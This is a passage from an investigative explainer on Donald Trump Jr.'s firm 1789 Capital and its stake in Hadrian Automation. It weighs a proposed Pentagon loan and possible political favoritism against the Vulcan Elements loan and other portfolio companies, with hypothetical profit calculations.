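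The number of funds has grown since. FINTRX's *1789 Capital Management*, an apparently later profile, lists 26 accounts with $2.7 billion. Another fund, 1789 Capital Lakehouse III, filed a Form D on 14 July 2026, according to Pipeline Road's *1789 Capital Lakehouse III LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). Its name probably refers to an investment other than Hadrian, since "lakehouse" is a term that the data company Databricks made popular, although the timing would fit Hadrian's August round three weeks later.

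1789 Capital's main growth fund is the most likely owner of the Hadrian shares. Its assets rose from $200 million to $2 billion during 2025 before it closed to new investors, according to Fox Business' *Patriotic Trump Jr.-backed firm sees assets soar, rolls out real estate fund*. ION Analytics reported more than 20 investments in the firm's "Fund I", which is probably the same fund. However, venture firms often split a large purchase between their main fund and a separate fund that buys shares in just one company. 1789 Capital could have done this with Hadrian, in which case outside investors would own part of Hadrian through a fund whose name doesn't indicate the connection.

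1789 Capital doesn't disclose its investors. Reuters reported that it accepts foreign money, including from government investment funds, if it considers the country "pro-American". The 2025 filing data attributes all of the firm's assets to American clients, but those clients are the firm's funds. An American fund can have foreign investors, so the data doesn't rule out foreign money in Hadrian.

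The filings disclose even less about Trump Jr.'s pay. Law Street Media's *1789 Capital Raises $861 Million for MAGA Investments* found that the firm's first Form ADV refers to him as "DTJ" and describes a New York court order against him, which he was appealing. Form ADV lists an advisory firm's ownership only in broad ranges, and partners don't have to report how they divide a fund's profits.

### How a partner makes money from Hadrian

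A partner in a venture capital firm can profit from a company in the firm's portfolio in three main ways.

Management fees are the steadiest source of income. Investors typically pay a fund's managers about 2 percent of the fund's size each year. According to its FINTRX profile, 1789 Capital charges both a percentage of assets and a performance fee, but the profile does not give the rates. At 2 percent, a $2 billion fund would bring in $40 million a year to pay for salaries and offices, and anything left over would go to the firm's owners. A rise in Hadrian's share price would add little to these fees directly, because many funds charge fees on the amount invested rather than its current value. But a big success would help 1789 Capital raise its next fund, which it expected to start planning in the second half of 2026, according to ION Analytics.

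Carried interest is the managers' share of a fund's profits, often 20 percent, and it is usually worth far more when investments do well. Investors first get back the money they put in and, in many funds, a minimum return before the managers take anything.

In a main fund with 20 companies, losses on other investments can wipe out the managers' carried interest from Hadrian, while in a fund that owns only Hadrian shares, their reward depends on Hadrian alone. This difference may be small for 1789 Capital at present. Axios' *1789 Capital closes $1.2B real estate fund* (2026) confirmed the main fund's return of roughly 200 percent, which is almost certainly above any promised minimum, so the managers would receive about 20 cents of each further dollar of profit.

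Partners also usually invest some of their own money in their funds, often without paying fees on it. Trump Jr. could have done this or bought Hadrian shares directly, but the amount, if any, is unknown. Some partners take posts at companies their funds have invested in, and may receive shares for it. Reuters found that Trump Jr. was an adviser to the betting site Polymarket and a director of the online pharmacy BlinkRx, but did not report a similar post at Hadrian.

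### A hypothetical stake of 2 percent

Suppose 1789 Capital owns 2 percent of Hadrian, and Hadrian's valuation doubles from $7.87 billion to $15.74 billion with no new shares issued. Suppose also that 1789 Capital takes 20 percent of the profit on that stake and that one partner receives a quarter of 1789 Capital's share. The 2 percent stake and the partner's quarter are invented, and the 20 percent is only the industry's usual rate.

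Value of the stake today = $7.87 billion × 2% = $157.4 million

Value after doubling = $15.74 billion × 2% = $314.8 million

Gain = $314.8 million − $157.4 million = $157.4 million

Carried interest = $157.4 million × 20% = $31.5 million

One partner's part = $31.5 million × 25% = $7.9 million

The fund's investors would keep the other $125.9 million. If the partner had also supplied 1 percent of the fund's money, the partner would receive about $1.6 million more.

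The result depends heavily on the size of the stake:

| 1789 Capital's stake | Value today | Gain if Hadrian doubles | Carried interest | One partner's quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $39 million | $39 million | $7.9 million | $2.0 million |
| 2% | $157 million | $157 million | $31.5 million | $7.9 million |
| 5% | $394 million | $394 million | $78.7 million | $19.7 million |

These sums would add modestly to Trump Jr.'s wealth. *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $300 million, about six times what it was before his father's re-election, according to 1100 Pennsylvania's *Trump Is Worth $2.3 Billion More Than When He Was Re-Elected*. A payment of $7.9 million would be less than 3 percent of his estimated fortune.

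Trump Jr. may already have gained as much from Hadrian without the loan. If 1789 Capital had invested $50 million at January's share price, the fourfold rise by August would have produced a profit of about $153 million, almost the same as in the example. But partners would normally not receive their part of the profit until the fund sold its shares, which do not trade on a stock exchange.

### Why a loan can raise the value of shares

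A company that takes a loan owes as much as it receives, so the loan does not make it richer on the day it arrives. Shareholders gain if the company can borrow cheaply, or if it earns more from the money than the loan costs.

The loan's biggest benefit for Hadrian's owners might be avoiding a sale of new shares. If Hadrian raised $15 billion by selling shares at August's price, its current shareholders would own only 34 percent of the company, and a 2 percent stake would shrink to 0.7 percent. With a loan, 1789 Capital would keep its 2 percent stake and its full share of any later profit.

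A low interest rate would help too. If private lenders charged 10 percent and OSC charged 5 percent, Hadrian would save $750 million a year on the full amount, nearly a tenth of its August valuation. Private lenders might also refuse to lend so much at any rate, in which case the loan would let Hadrian build factories it otherwise could not.

Borrowing also increases what shareholders could gain. If Hadrian spent the $15 billion on factories that turned out to be worth $20 billion, the extra $5 billion would belong to its shareholders, including $100 million to an investor with 2 percent. If the factories turned out to be worth only $10 billion, the shareholders would bear the loss first, up to the value of their shares, and the government would bear the rest.

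Investors may also treat a federal loan as a sign that more orders will follow. After the Pentagon announced its much smaller loan to Vulcan Elements, estimates of that company's value rose tenfold, according to ProPublica's *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan*. Hadrian is unlikely to see a tenfold rise, since its August valuation was already almost four times what Vulcan reached. Investors in the August round may also have paid more per share because they expected some federal lending.

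### What could reduce the gain

If Hadrian failed, the government and other creditors, such as those behind the Morgan Stanley loan, would have a claim on its assets ahead of shareholders, and 1789 Capital could lose its whole investment. Trump Jr. would lose less than the fund's investors. A partner receives a share of the fund's profits, called carried interest, but can lose only their own money in the fund and sometimes carried interest already paid out. That gives partners a reason to favor bold expansion with borrowed money.

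OSC could claim part of the gain for taxpayers by taking warrants, as the Pentagon did with Vulcan. The Commerce Department also took $50 million of Vulcan's shares, as Raskin (2026) noted in a letter to 1789 Capital. Suppose the Pentagon received the right to buy, at August's price, new Hadrian shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones. If the company's value then doubled, the gain on a 2 percent stake would fall from $157 million to $143 million, and the partner's part from $7.9 million to $7.2 million. These warrants would give taxpayers a useful return but would hardly change Trump Jr.'s incentives.

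Requiring Hadrian to raise more private money would have a larger effect. If Hadrian sold shares at August's price to raise the $3.75 billion that the Energy Department's limit would require, a 2 percent stake would fall to about 1.4 percent. OSC could also bar Hadrian from paying dividends or buying back shares until it had repaid the loan, which would delay some payouts to investors.

Faisal reported that Hadrian had described a consortium to reporters. That arrangement could reduce Trump Jr.'s gain more than anything else could. If other manufacturers borrowed most of the money and owned most of the factories, Hadrian's shareholders would profit only from Hadrian's part and from any fees for designing or running the other factories.

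### The other investors would gain too

If 1789 Capital owns 2 percent of Hadrian, other shareholders, including JPMorganChase and clients of T. Rowe Price, would receive 98 percent of any increase in its value. Hadrian's factory technicians also receive shares through a program that the company planned to expand with part of the August money, according to GovCon Wire.

The loan is less likely to be simply a scheme to enrich the president's son, because on the figures above Hadrian's value would have to rise by about $1,000 for one partner to receive $1 in carried interest. The investor list is also good evidence that Hadrian can attract money on its merits. Founders Fund and Lux Capital backed it years before 1789 Capital did, and large institutions with no known stake in Trump Jr.'s success paid the August price.

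The conflict of interest remains even though other investors would also gain. A loan to Hadrian benefits every shareholder, so an official who wanted to please Trump Jr. could not raise the value of only his firm's shares. The official would be no worse off if the other investors profited too, since taxpayers would carry the risk.

Politics may still have played a part in the other investors' decisions. A bank or fund manager could believe in Hadrian's factories and also expect its connections in Washington to bring in orders. 1789 Capital is one such connection, and Founders Fund is another. Founders Fund's co-founder Peter Thiel is a major Republican donor who helped finance the early political work of 1789 Capital's co-founder Christopher Buskirk, Reuters reported. Founders Fund has held its Hadrian shares for longer than 1789 Capital has and may well own more of the company.

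## Is there evidence that political connections helped Hadrian?

As of 5 December 2026, nobody had published evidence that Trump Jr. or the White House asked the Pentagon to lend to Hadrian. The suspicion of political influence comes mainly from timing. 1789 Capital invested in Hadrian in July 2025 and again in January 2026, and in March Hadrian won almost $1 billion from the Army and Navy. 1789 Capital's connections could explain that timing, but so could the fund picking a company that was about to do well.

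### Investments and awards in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2024 | Trump Jr. joins 1789 Capital |
| 4 July 2025 | President Trump signs the budget law that later pays the Navy's share of Hadrian's factories |
| 17 July 2025 | Hadrian announces 1789 Capital's first funding round |
| 9 January 2026 | Hadrian announces another round, again with 1789 Capital |
| January 2026 | The Army invites proposals to modernize its arsenals and depots |
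| 17 March 2026 | The Army gives Hadrian a contract worth up to $80 million |
| 20 March 2026 | The Navy and Hadrian announce a $2.4 billion partnership, with $900 million from the Navy |
| 6 August 2026 | Hadrian announces its largest round, with 1789 Capital among the investors |
| 24 November 2026 | ProPublica reports the proposed loan |

The Army contract came eight months after 1789 Capital's first investment and less than ten weeks after Hadrian announced the second. The August investment came after both awards, so it can't explain them.

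It is unclear whether the March awards were Hadrian's first federal contracts. The procurement page for the Army deal, HigherGov's *W911RQ26CA011* (2026), covers only that contract. Hadrian had made military parts for years, but it sold many of them to larger contractors, and federal spending databases list those sales under the larger company's name, if at all. A search for contracts in Hadrian's own name could therefore make its military business look newer than it is. If the company had no earlier federal contracts, the jump to almost $1 billion would be more surprising.

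### The Army contract

Other companies could have competed for the Army contract. The Army posted a "commercial solutions opening" in January 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026). In this kind of contest, an agency describes a problem and companies propose their own products or technology to solve it. Officials judge each proposal on its merits and can accept one without ranking it against the rest.

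Hadrian will set up an automated factory at Red River Army Depot in Texarkana, Texas, to make weapon components, including parts for small drones. The Army committed $39.2 million at the start, and the total could reach $80 million. Hadrian is due to finish the work by 16 March 2027.

Only Hadrian bid, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for March 17, 2026* (2026), the Pentagon's list of that day's large awards. The Army had no other price to compare with Hadrian's, but this was not unusual. One of the three other Army contracts on the list, for custodial services at Fort Bragg, also drew a single bid. Other parts of the military awarded several contracts that day without competition, including $470 million of engine work to Pratt & Whitney.

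The open invitation doesn't rule out favoritism, because officials can write requirements that only one company is likely to meet. The Army also went from invitation to award in eleven weeks at most, which gave newcomers little time. After choosing Hadrian, it planned to spend another 90 days refining the terms with the company.

HigherGov lists the contract under "full and open competition after exclusion of sources". Agencies use that category when they exclude at least one supplier, sometimes to build up an alternative. HigherGov doesn't name an excluded company, and the contracting office may have chosen the category because it was the closest match for an unusual procedure. The text of the January invitation would be better evidence, because rival automation companies could say whether they might have met its requirements.

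The contracting office at Red River made the award, and senior Army leaders praised it. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, called it a "prime example" of using commercial innovation. Lt. Gen. Chris Mohan, who commands Army Materiel Command, praised advanced manufacturing more generally. Both men gave ordinary military reasons, and neither mentioned Hadrian's investors.

### The Navy partnership

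The Navy's $900 million is 23 times what the Army first committed, and the Navy's choice of Hadrian is much harder to trace. The Navy did not say in its announcement how it had chosen the company or whether others could compete. Navy Secretary John Phelan did not explain this either in the published version of his speech at the Alabama factory.

Phelan called the deal a "novel transaction". Hadrian puts in more than $1.5 billion first, and the Navy then adds its money as the company shows results. He said the Navy would have some protection if the project failed and a share of the gains if it succeeded, but he gave no details. He may have meant one of the flexible agreements that Congress has exempted from many contracting rules. Some of these agreements require less competition.

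The contract pays for "non-recurring engineering" at three factories, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). This is the one-time work of designing and setting up production, so the Navy will presumably pay for the parts separately.

Hadrian had probably not raised $1.5 billion by March. Kimachia, in *Hadrian raises $1.37bn to accelerate automated US factories*, put its total funding at about $2 billion after the August round, so it had raised only about $630 million before then. Hadrian must have planned to borrow the rest or raise it later, and the Navy's promise would have made both easier. Some of 1789 Capital's August investment may therefore be paying for the private share of a deal that the Navy had already announced.

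#### Who supported it?

Phelan, a financier who had raised money for Trump's 2024 campaign, was the deal's most prominent champion. He told the crowd in Alabama that it "wouldn't be happening without President Trump's leadership and Congress". The remark is poor evidence that the president helped choose Hadrian, because Phelan was crediting him with an executive order on shipbuilding and with the 2025 budget law, which Phelan said had secured $29.2 billion, and because political appointees routinely thank the president at such events.

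The speech is better evidence of support from Congress. Phelan thanked seven members, most of them from Alabama, and said that three had each "fought to ensure these investments became reality". He also thanked Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, who chair the Senate and House armed services committees. So politics may well have helped, through legislators seeking jobs for their states as they often do, but that would explain the choice of Alabama better than the choice of Hadrian.

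The Navy also had practical reasons to want the factory. Defense One reported that Vice Adm. Robert Gaucher, who oversees submarine production, estimated that building two attack submarines and one missile submarine a year would take about 70 million hours of work. He wanted more workers, higher productivity and parts that arrived just before shipyards needed them. The Navy had spent roughly $9.8 billion on submarine suppliers since 2018, so its interest in such factories began long before Trump Jr. joined 1789 Capital.

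Even so, $900 million is a lot to give one young company. It is about 9 percent of that $9.8 billion, and the Alabama plant had not yet made its first submarine part. The serious need for more parts justifies the spending, but the Navy should still explain why it chose Hadrian.

### Hadrian's connections to the administration

Hadrian's best-documented connections are through its investors, and several have nothing to do with Trump Jr.:

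- 1789 Capital has a second tie to the administration through its co-founder Christopher Buskirk. He and JD Vance, now the vice president, founded the Rockbridge Network, a group of conservative donors.
- Peter Thiel's Founders Fund co-led the July 2025 round, as reported in Washington Technology's *Hadrian secures $260M in Series C capital* (2025). Thiel once employed Vance and gave about $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.
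- Andreessen Horowitz also invested, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*. The firm's two founders endorsed Trump in July 2024.
- Valor Equity Partners appears among the leaders of the August round in Manufacturing Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to scale US defense manufacturing*. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, worked in 2025 for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project.

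Hadrian would therefore have had political connections in Washington without 1789 Capital. If investigators found that a senior official had helped the company, they would still need to establish on whose behalf the official had acted. Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz also bought their first shares in Hadrian while Joe Biden was president, when a link to Trump was worth much less.

Hadrian's own lobbying and its executives' political donations are a separate question, which public filings can help answer. Campaigns and parties must report the names of people who give them more than $200, and lobbyists must report their clients and fees. These filings would not normally cover a private conversation between an investor and an official.

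### The denials

Reporters asked the Pentagon whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 Capital had lobbied for the loan. According to Kimmins, the Pentagon replied that no company gets preferential treatment and that investors and political connections "play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions. That reply does not answer whether any of them had lobbied.

ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had given the same answer about Vulcan Elements, although a White House aide had intervened in that company's loan. The answer appears to be a standard reply and deserves little weight on its own.

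1789 Capital said it stays out of its portfolio companies' efforts to win government contracts. It described Hadrian as an opportunity to strengthen American industry "while pursuing compelling returns for our investors", and said it aims to reduce dependence on China. The firm had said it did not learn of the Vulcan loan before it was public, but its published reply on Hadrian contains no similar claim about what it knew.

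Kimmins reported that Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said Trump Jr. had nothing to do with the government considering Hadrian for contracts and takes no part in running the company. It is fairer to read this denial as covering the loan, even though a loan is not a procurement contract, because reporters were asking about the loan.

In the Vulcan case, a spokesperson for Trump Jr. said that he doesn't discuss companies he has invested in with federal officials, which would also apply to Hadrian. A single message or meeting could disprove this. People with something to hide would also deny involvement, but such a specific denial is risky when Democrats are about to take control of both chambers of Congress, so it is stronger evidence than the Pentagon's general denial.

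The White House knew about the Hadrian proposal by late November, when one of its officials told reporters that the company had approached the Pentagon. If Hadrian did make the first approach, its loan began differently from Vulcan's, which the White House requested. But the White House has a motive to give this account, and Hadrian could still have received help later.

### What the timing can show

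Congressman Jamie Raskin, who is investigating 1789 Capital, has made an argument based on the timing of its investments. He demanded records from four companies, including Hadrian, that benefited from federal contracts or policies after the firm invested in them, according to PBS News' *Rep. Raskin expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (2026).

That is a good reason to ask for records but weak evidence of influence. The firm's main fund has made more than 20 investments, and Raskin chose companies that had benefited. To learn whether 1789 Capital's companies do unusually well in Washington, one would also have to count those that got nothing and compare the whole group with similar companies that other funds backed.

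Altimeter and T. Rowe Price also bought Hadrian shares in the months before the March awards, and nobody has suggested that either firm arranged the awards.

The more likely Hadrian was to win the awards anyway, the less the dates suggest influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion of influence. The observer thinks influence would give Hadrian an 80 percent chance of a large award within eight months, and that a similar company without connections would have a 50 percent chance.

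Chance of influence after the award = (20% × 80%) ÷ (20% × 80% + 80% × 50%) = 29%

If the unconnected company had only a 5 percent chance, the answer would be 80 percent. The dates can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on that chance.

Hadrian probably had a fairly high chance of winning the Army contract without connections, since it was the only bidder and the work suited it. The Navy's choice deserves closer examination because a $900 million award is rare for any startup. But the Navy had just received money for the kind of factories Hadrian was offering to build, and few other companies were offering to build them.

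#### Three explanations

| Explanation | What would have happened | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Someone pressed officials to help Hadrian, or officials favored it without being asked | Messages and call logs; senior officials overruling staff; easier terms than similar companies received |
| Advance knowledge | 1789 Capital knew of an award before the public did | Hadrian's briefings to investors; 1789 Capital's internal memos and their dates |
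| Picking likely winners | 1789 Capital judged from public information that Hadrian would get federal work | Memos that cite budgets and customers; similar success at companies without ties to Trump |

These explanations can overlap. A fund could choose a promising company, learn about its coming contracts and then help it win more.

The third explanation has the most public evidence. Congressional Republicans proposed large sums for shipbuilding in the spring of 2025, and the president signed the law 13 days before Hadrian announced 1789 Capital's first investment. In that announcement, Hadrian described dedicated teams for shipbuilding and naval production. The company already worked for established defense contractors, so an investor could see without inside information that it might win Navy work.

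There is also a public explanation for the loan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in late June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told executives from more than a dozen defense technology firms that the Pentagon urgently needed their help to restock its weapons. The war with Iran was using up missiles and interceptors. Whether or not Hadrian's executives were there, any investor could see that demand for munitions factories was growing. When Hadrian raised money that August, Washington Technology noted the company's keen interest in munitions and autonomous systems. Still, Faturechi and Davis found it unclear whether the proposed factories were meant to fix those shortages.

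Some advance knowledge is also likely, though it may be innocent. Companies that sell shares privately usually tell investors about the contracts they expect to win. Hadrian and the Navy announced a $2.4 billion deal ten weeks after the January round, and a deal of that size normally takes months to negotiate. The January investors, including T. Rowe Price, may well have heard about it from Hadrian. It would be much more serious if a government official had told 1789 Capital something the other investors did not know.

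Influence is the hardest of the three to rule out because it can occur without any communication. Hadrian named 1789 Capital in its funding announcements, and an official who wanted to please the president's family could have favored the company without being asked. Trump Jr.'s denial would then be true, and there might be no messages to find. The best evidence would come from comparing Hadrian's treatment with that of similar companies.

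The loan offers a chance to make that comparison. Pentagon staff have already put their doubts about Hadrian's growth and hiring in writing. The case for influence would be much stronger if senior officials approved the full amount without answering those doubts, and on easier terms than OSC gave other borrowers. It would be weaker if they reduced the loan or made Hadrian prove itself at a few factories first.

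It would also help to know when Hadrian first proposed the loan. If it did so before the August round closed, 1789 Capital may have bought its newest shares knowing that billions of dollars in federal lending might follow, as may JPMorganChase and the other investors. If Hadrian proposed the loan later, the August investors could not have known about the proposal, though they may have guessed that a company with $900 million from the Navy would soon ask for more.

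## What happened at Vulcan Elements and other companies 1789 Capital backed?

Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina startup that makes rare earth magnets, is the only company backed by 1789 Capital for which reporters have documented White House help. Peter Navarro, a senior adviser to the president and a friend of Trump Jr., asked the Pentagon to lend to Vulcan, and the Pentagon promised $620 million. For 1789 Capital's other companies, the suspicion of favoritism is based mostly on timing, and some of the federal contracts that critics list came before the firm invested.

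### Vulcan's loan

A Harvard Business School student launched Vulcan, a magnet maker, in 2023. The military needs its kind of magnet for drones and satellites, and China dominates the processing of the metals used to make these magnets. Vulcan opened its first factory in March 2025, having raised less than $10 million.

The company already had small defense contracts by then. House Judiciary Committee Democrats wrote that it had not fulfilled any government contracts by election day in 2024 and had won nine by August 2025. Faturechi reported that the contracts began under President Biden. Both accounts can be right, because the Democrats' eight-month count includes Biden's last weeks in office.

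In August 2025 Vulcan announced $65 million from investors, including several million dollars from 1789 Capital. Bloomberg put the company's value at around $200 million at about that time.

Two announcements of federal money followed three months later. On 3 November Vulcan announced a partnership with the government and ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company that refines rare earths. The announcement, which Research Triangle Park (2025) published, describes a plant that could make 10,000 metric tons of magnets, financed partly by a $620 million "Direct Loan" from the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC). Reuters listed the rest of the money: $550 million from private sources, $50 million from the Commerce Department in exchange for shares, and an $80 million loan to ReElement, which private money would match.

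The Pentagon's own announcement was more cautious. Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment* covers the same two loans but promises them only if the companies first meet legal and financial requirements, which the Pentagon did not detail. Democratic senators dated the announcement to 21 November in a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in January. The government had only promised Vulcan the $620 million in 2025, though later articles often say the company "received" it that year.

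The Commerce Department's $50 million came from a semiconductor program. NIST, the Commerce agency that announced the grant, justified it by citing Vulcan's partnerships with makers of chips and chip equipment.

Estimates of Vulcan's value then rose to around $2 billion. The House Democrats called this a 900 percent return for early investors, which would be a tenfold increase. That figure is probably too high, because the $2 billion may include cash from new investors. If it includes the full $550 million of private money, and all of that bought new shares, the early investors' shares still rose about sevenfold in value in less than a year.

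### Navarro's request

In May 2026 Faturechi reported that Navarro had initiated the loan. OSC staff learned of the White House request around September or October 2025. "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done," one person involved recalled. The Pentagon was considering dozens of companies, and a Pentagon official said Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had started. OSC normally vets a company for many months, but staff worked late nights and finished this deal in weeks.

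The officials spoke anonymously, but Faturechi also reviewed Pentagon records, which he called "quite explicit" in a radio interview transcribed in KBIA's *White House asked Pentagon to loan money to a company* (2026). The White House did not deny Navarro's role, and its statement named him among the officials working to secure mineral supplies "at Trump Speed". The evidence that he made the request is therefore strong. It is less clear whether he gave an order or a recommendation, and why he chose Vulcan.

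Friendship is one possible reason. Trump Jr. visited Navarro while Navarro was imprisoned for defying a congressional subpoena, and Navarro dedicated his latest book to a small group that included Trump Jr. A week before the loan became public, Trump Jr. interviewed Navarro on his streaming show and urged his nearly 2 million subscribers to buy the book. They talked about rare earths but did not mention Vulcan. One defense official said Navarro's request had reached the Pentagon not long before.

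Navarro also had a policy reason for wanting an American magnet factory quickly. He often speaks about China's hold on rare earths, and in 2025 China restricted exports of some of them. That doesn't explain as well why he wanted Vulcan's factory, since the company had fewer than 50 employees and one small plant. *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a *Washington Post* article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that OSC had moved Vulcan ahead of other companies waiting for loans.

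In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon might not lend to ReElement after all. After announcing the loan, officials had become concerned about the company's revenue forecasts and its ability to scale up its technology. Without the haste, a normal review might have revealed these problems before the Pentagon made a public promise. But the promise was conditional, so the Pentagon could still back out.

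#### The replies

Everyone who answered Faturechi denied favoritism:

- The White House said that the president's team was working with private industry in the interest of the American people.
- The Pentagon gave its standard reply that political connections play no role in funding. Asked about the pace, a spokesperson said that officials balance "lightning speed with rigorous diligence".
- Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said that he had not spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and "has no knowledge about how this deal came together".
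- 1789 Capital said that it had played no role and had not known about the loan before the public did.

Navarro and Vulcan did not respond to him, but Vulcan told the *Washington Post* that it had neither requested nor encouraged its investors' help with the loan. The *Post*'s analysis appears in translation in Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026).

The denials from Trump Jr., 1789 Capital and Vulcan could all be true even though Navarro made the request. 1789 Capital's investment had been public since August, so Navarro could have known about it and helped a friend without being asked. He could also have acted for policy reasons alone. The Pentagon's reply is harder to believe, because a request from the president's adviser put Vulcan's loan on a faster track. Whatever Navarro's motive was, a political connection played a role.

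### How Hadrian's case compares

| | Vulcan | Hadrian, as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 Capital's first investment | About three months before the loan became public | 16 months before the proposed loan became public |
| Who proposed the loan | Navarro | Hadrian, according to a White House official |
| A friend of Trump Jr. involved | Navarro | None documented |
| Pace of the review | Weeks | Unknown; the Pentagon calls the talks early |
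| Staff doubts | Concerns about partner ReElement emerged after the announcement | Staff questioned Hadrian's growth and hiring before any commitment |
| Loan compared with valuation | About 3 times | 1.9 times |
| Private money per dollar of loan | 89 cents planned | 9 cents raised in August 2026 |
| Government's stake | Warrants and $50 million of shares | No terms announced |

The main similarity between Vulcan and Hadrian is that 1789 Capital already owned shares in each young company when the Pentagon considered lending it a very large sum. There is no documented White House request in Hadrian's case like the one that makes the Vulcan case so serious.

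That gap is some evidence that the White House made no such request for Hadrian, because Faturechi reported both stories. He and Davis had Pentagon records on Hadrian, and their article would probably have led with a White House request if the records had shown one. But the Vulcan request stayed secret for about six months after the Pentagon announced that loan, and Hadrian's talks became public much earlier in the process, so more records may still come out.

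Hadrian's proposal looks worse for taxpayers than Vulcan's in one respect. Private investors were supposed to put almost as much into Vulcan's plant as the Pentagon lent, a far larger share than Hadrian has raised so far. But Hadrian has much more manufacturing experience than Vulcan had.

### Five other companies

| Company | 1789 Capital's investment | Federal action | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
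| Anduril (weapons) | June 2025 | February 2025: takes over a $22 billion Army headset contract<br>March 2026: Army contract worth $20 billion<br>October 2026: $2.9 billion from the Navy for a factory | Headset contract first, the others after |
| Juul (e-cigarettes) | March 2025 | July 2025: regulators authorize five products | Investment first |
| Polymarket (betting) | Announced August 2025 | July 2025: Justice Department closes its investigation; regulators clear a US acquisition | Disputed |
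| GrabAGun (firearm sales) | Helped take it public in July 2025 | Later: proposed rule to ease home delivery of guns | Investment first |
| PsiQuantum (quantum computing) | Announced September 2025 | April 2025: $10.8 million Air Force contract<br>May 2026: Commerce Department plans $100 million | Air Force contract first, Commerce money after |

**Anduril** is the largest of the five and the weakest example of 1789 Capital's influence. It has won federal contracts since 2019, according to ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026), and its founder, Palmer Luckey, is himself a prominent Trump donor. House Democrats included the headset contract in their case against 1789 Capital, although their letter places the investment after the contract. The contract had already been reported in the news, so any investor, including 1789 Capital,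 could have known about it. The October deal is more relevant to Hadrian because it resembles Hadrian's Navy partnership. Anduril puts $3.7 billion into a factory for submarine parts, and the Navy pays the rest. Anduril did not answer ABC's questions.

**Juul** had been fighting for permission to sell its products since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected them in 2022. The agency withdrew that rejection in June 2024, under Biden, and resumed its review, so an investor in March 2025 could see a fair chance of approval. 1789 Capital bought a $5 million stake that month, four months before the FDA approved the products. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*, that Juul said it was reviewing the allegations closely and intended to cooperate with Congress.

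**Polymarket** is harder to judge. The public learned of 1789 Capital's stake on 26 August 2025, about six weeks after the Justice Department dropped its investigation of Polymarket. Congressman Jamie Raskin says that 1789 Capital had already invested when the department dropped the case. The date on the share purchase agreement would show whether he is right, and a purchase shortly before the decision would deserve an explanation. Polymarket did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

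**GrabAGun** called Raskin's allegations "baseless". It said the whole firearms industry knew that regulators were reviewing their rules, and that it had taken part only by submitting public comments. The rule would also help other online gun sellers. GrabAGun's shares had fallen 75 percent by August 2026, so having Trump Jr. on its board has not made it a success.

**PsiQuantum** won contracts under both Biden and Trump. The company told the *Washington Post* that 1789 Capital is one of many minority investors and is not involved in its operations. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has praised PsiQuantum's work with the Air Force, so partisanship alone is less likely to explain the company's success.

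### Is there a pattern?

These cases look striking together, but critics picked them for their success, and chance alone would produce some successes. Suppose 20 companies each have a one in four chance of winning a large contract or a favorable ruling in a given period, without any help. On average five will succeed, which is enough for a suspicious-looking list. (The one in four is invented.)

Some lists also overlook whether a contract came before 1789 Capital's investment. In their January letter, the senators listed four sets of Pentagon contracts to 1789 Capital companies, together worth $70.7 million. Almost four fifths of that money came from two contracts in April 2025, PsiQuantum's and a $45 million contract to the chip company Cerebras. PsiQuantum announced 1789 Capital's investment five months later. Il Foglio reported that 1789 Capital acquired a significant stake in Cerebras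 in late 2025. Unless 1789 Capital held earlier stakes that it didn't disclose, most of the $70.7 million went to companies it did not yet own shares in.

#### How many companies received nothing?

Roughly half of 1789 Capital's portfolio companies, or fewer, seem to have federal contracts. The exact share is not known outside the firm, which has not published a full list of its investments. Its main fund has made more than 20. The *Washington Post* found 15 companies with Pentagon business and investment from either of the president's two eldest sons, and 1789 Capital had backed 11 of them. Many of its other companies sell to consumers and would not seek federal contracts.

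The amounts are also very uneven. SpaceX and Anduril account for 97 percent of the $3.2 billion that went directly to the 15 companies after the sons invested, and both were large contractors long before that. The other 13 received $103 million, plus nearly $1.8 billion in longer-term commitments. If the $1.8 billion includes the Navy's $900 million for Hadrian and the $620 million loan to Vulcan, those two companies account for about 84 percent of it. The AI company Perplexity has won at least $1.6 million. There is little sign of large favors across the whole portfolio, but two young companies did exceptionally well.

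Ten of the 15 companies had federal business before the sons invested, eight of them under Biden. The other five won their first federal contracts afterwards, while Trump was president. Those five are the best place for investigators to look, since they had no earlier federal business to explain their success.

A count of contracts can also leave out other ways companies benefit from the government. Juul and Polymarket, for example, needed regulators' permission, not federal money. Another example is BlinkRx, an online pharmacy that 1789 Capital has also backed. Democrats asked whether it had coordinated with the administration over TrumpRx, the government's drug-price website. BlinkRx replied that it had learned of the site "from press reports", according to *Companies see boost from Trump admin after adding Don Jr*, an article by the watchdog group CREW.

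#### How did similar companies do?

CNN reported in July 2026 that ten defense, space and software companies in 1789 Capital's portfolio won over $1.6 billion in federal contracts and grants in the first 500 days of Trump's second term, 79 percent more than in the last 500 days of Biden's term. Senate Democrats' *Trump Cashes In As Americans’ Costs Climb* quotes the figures.

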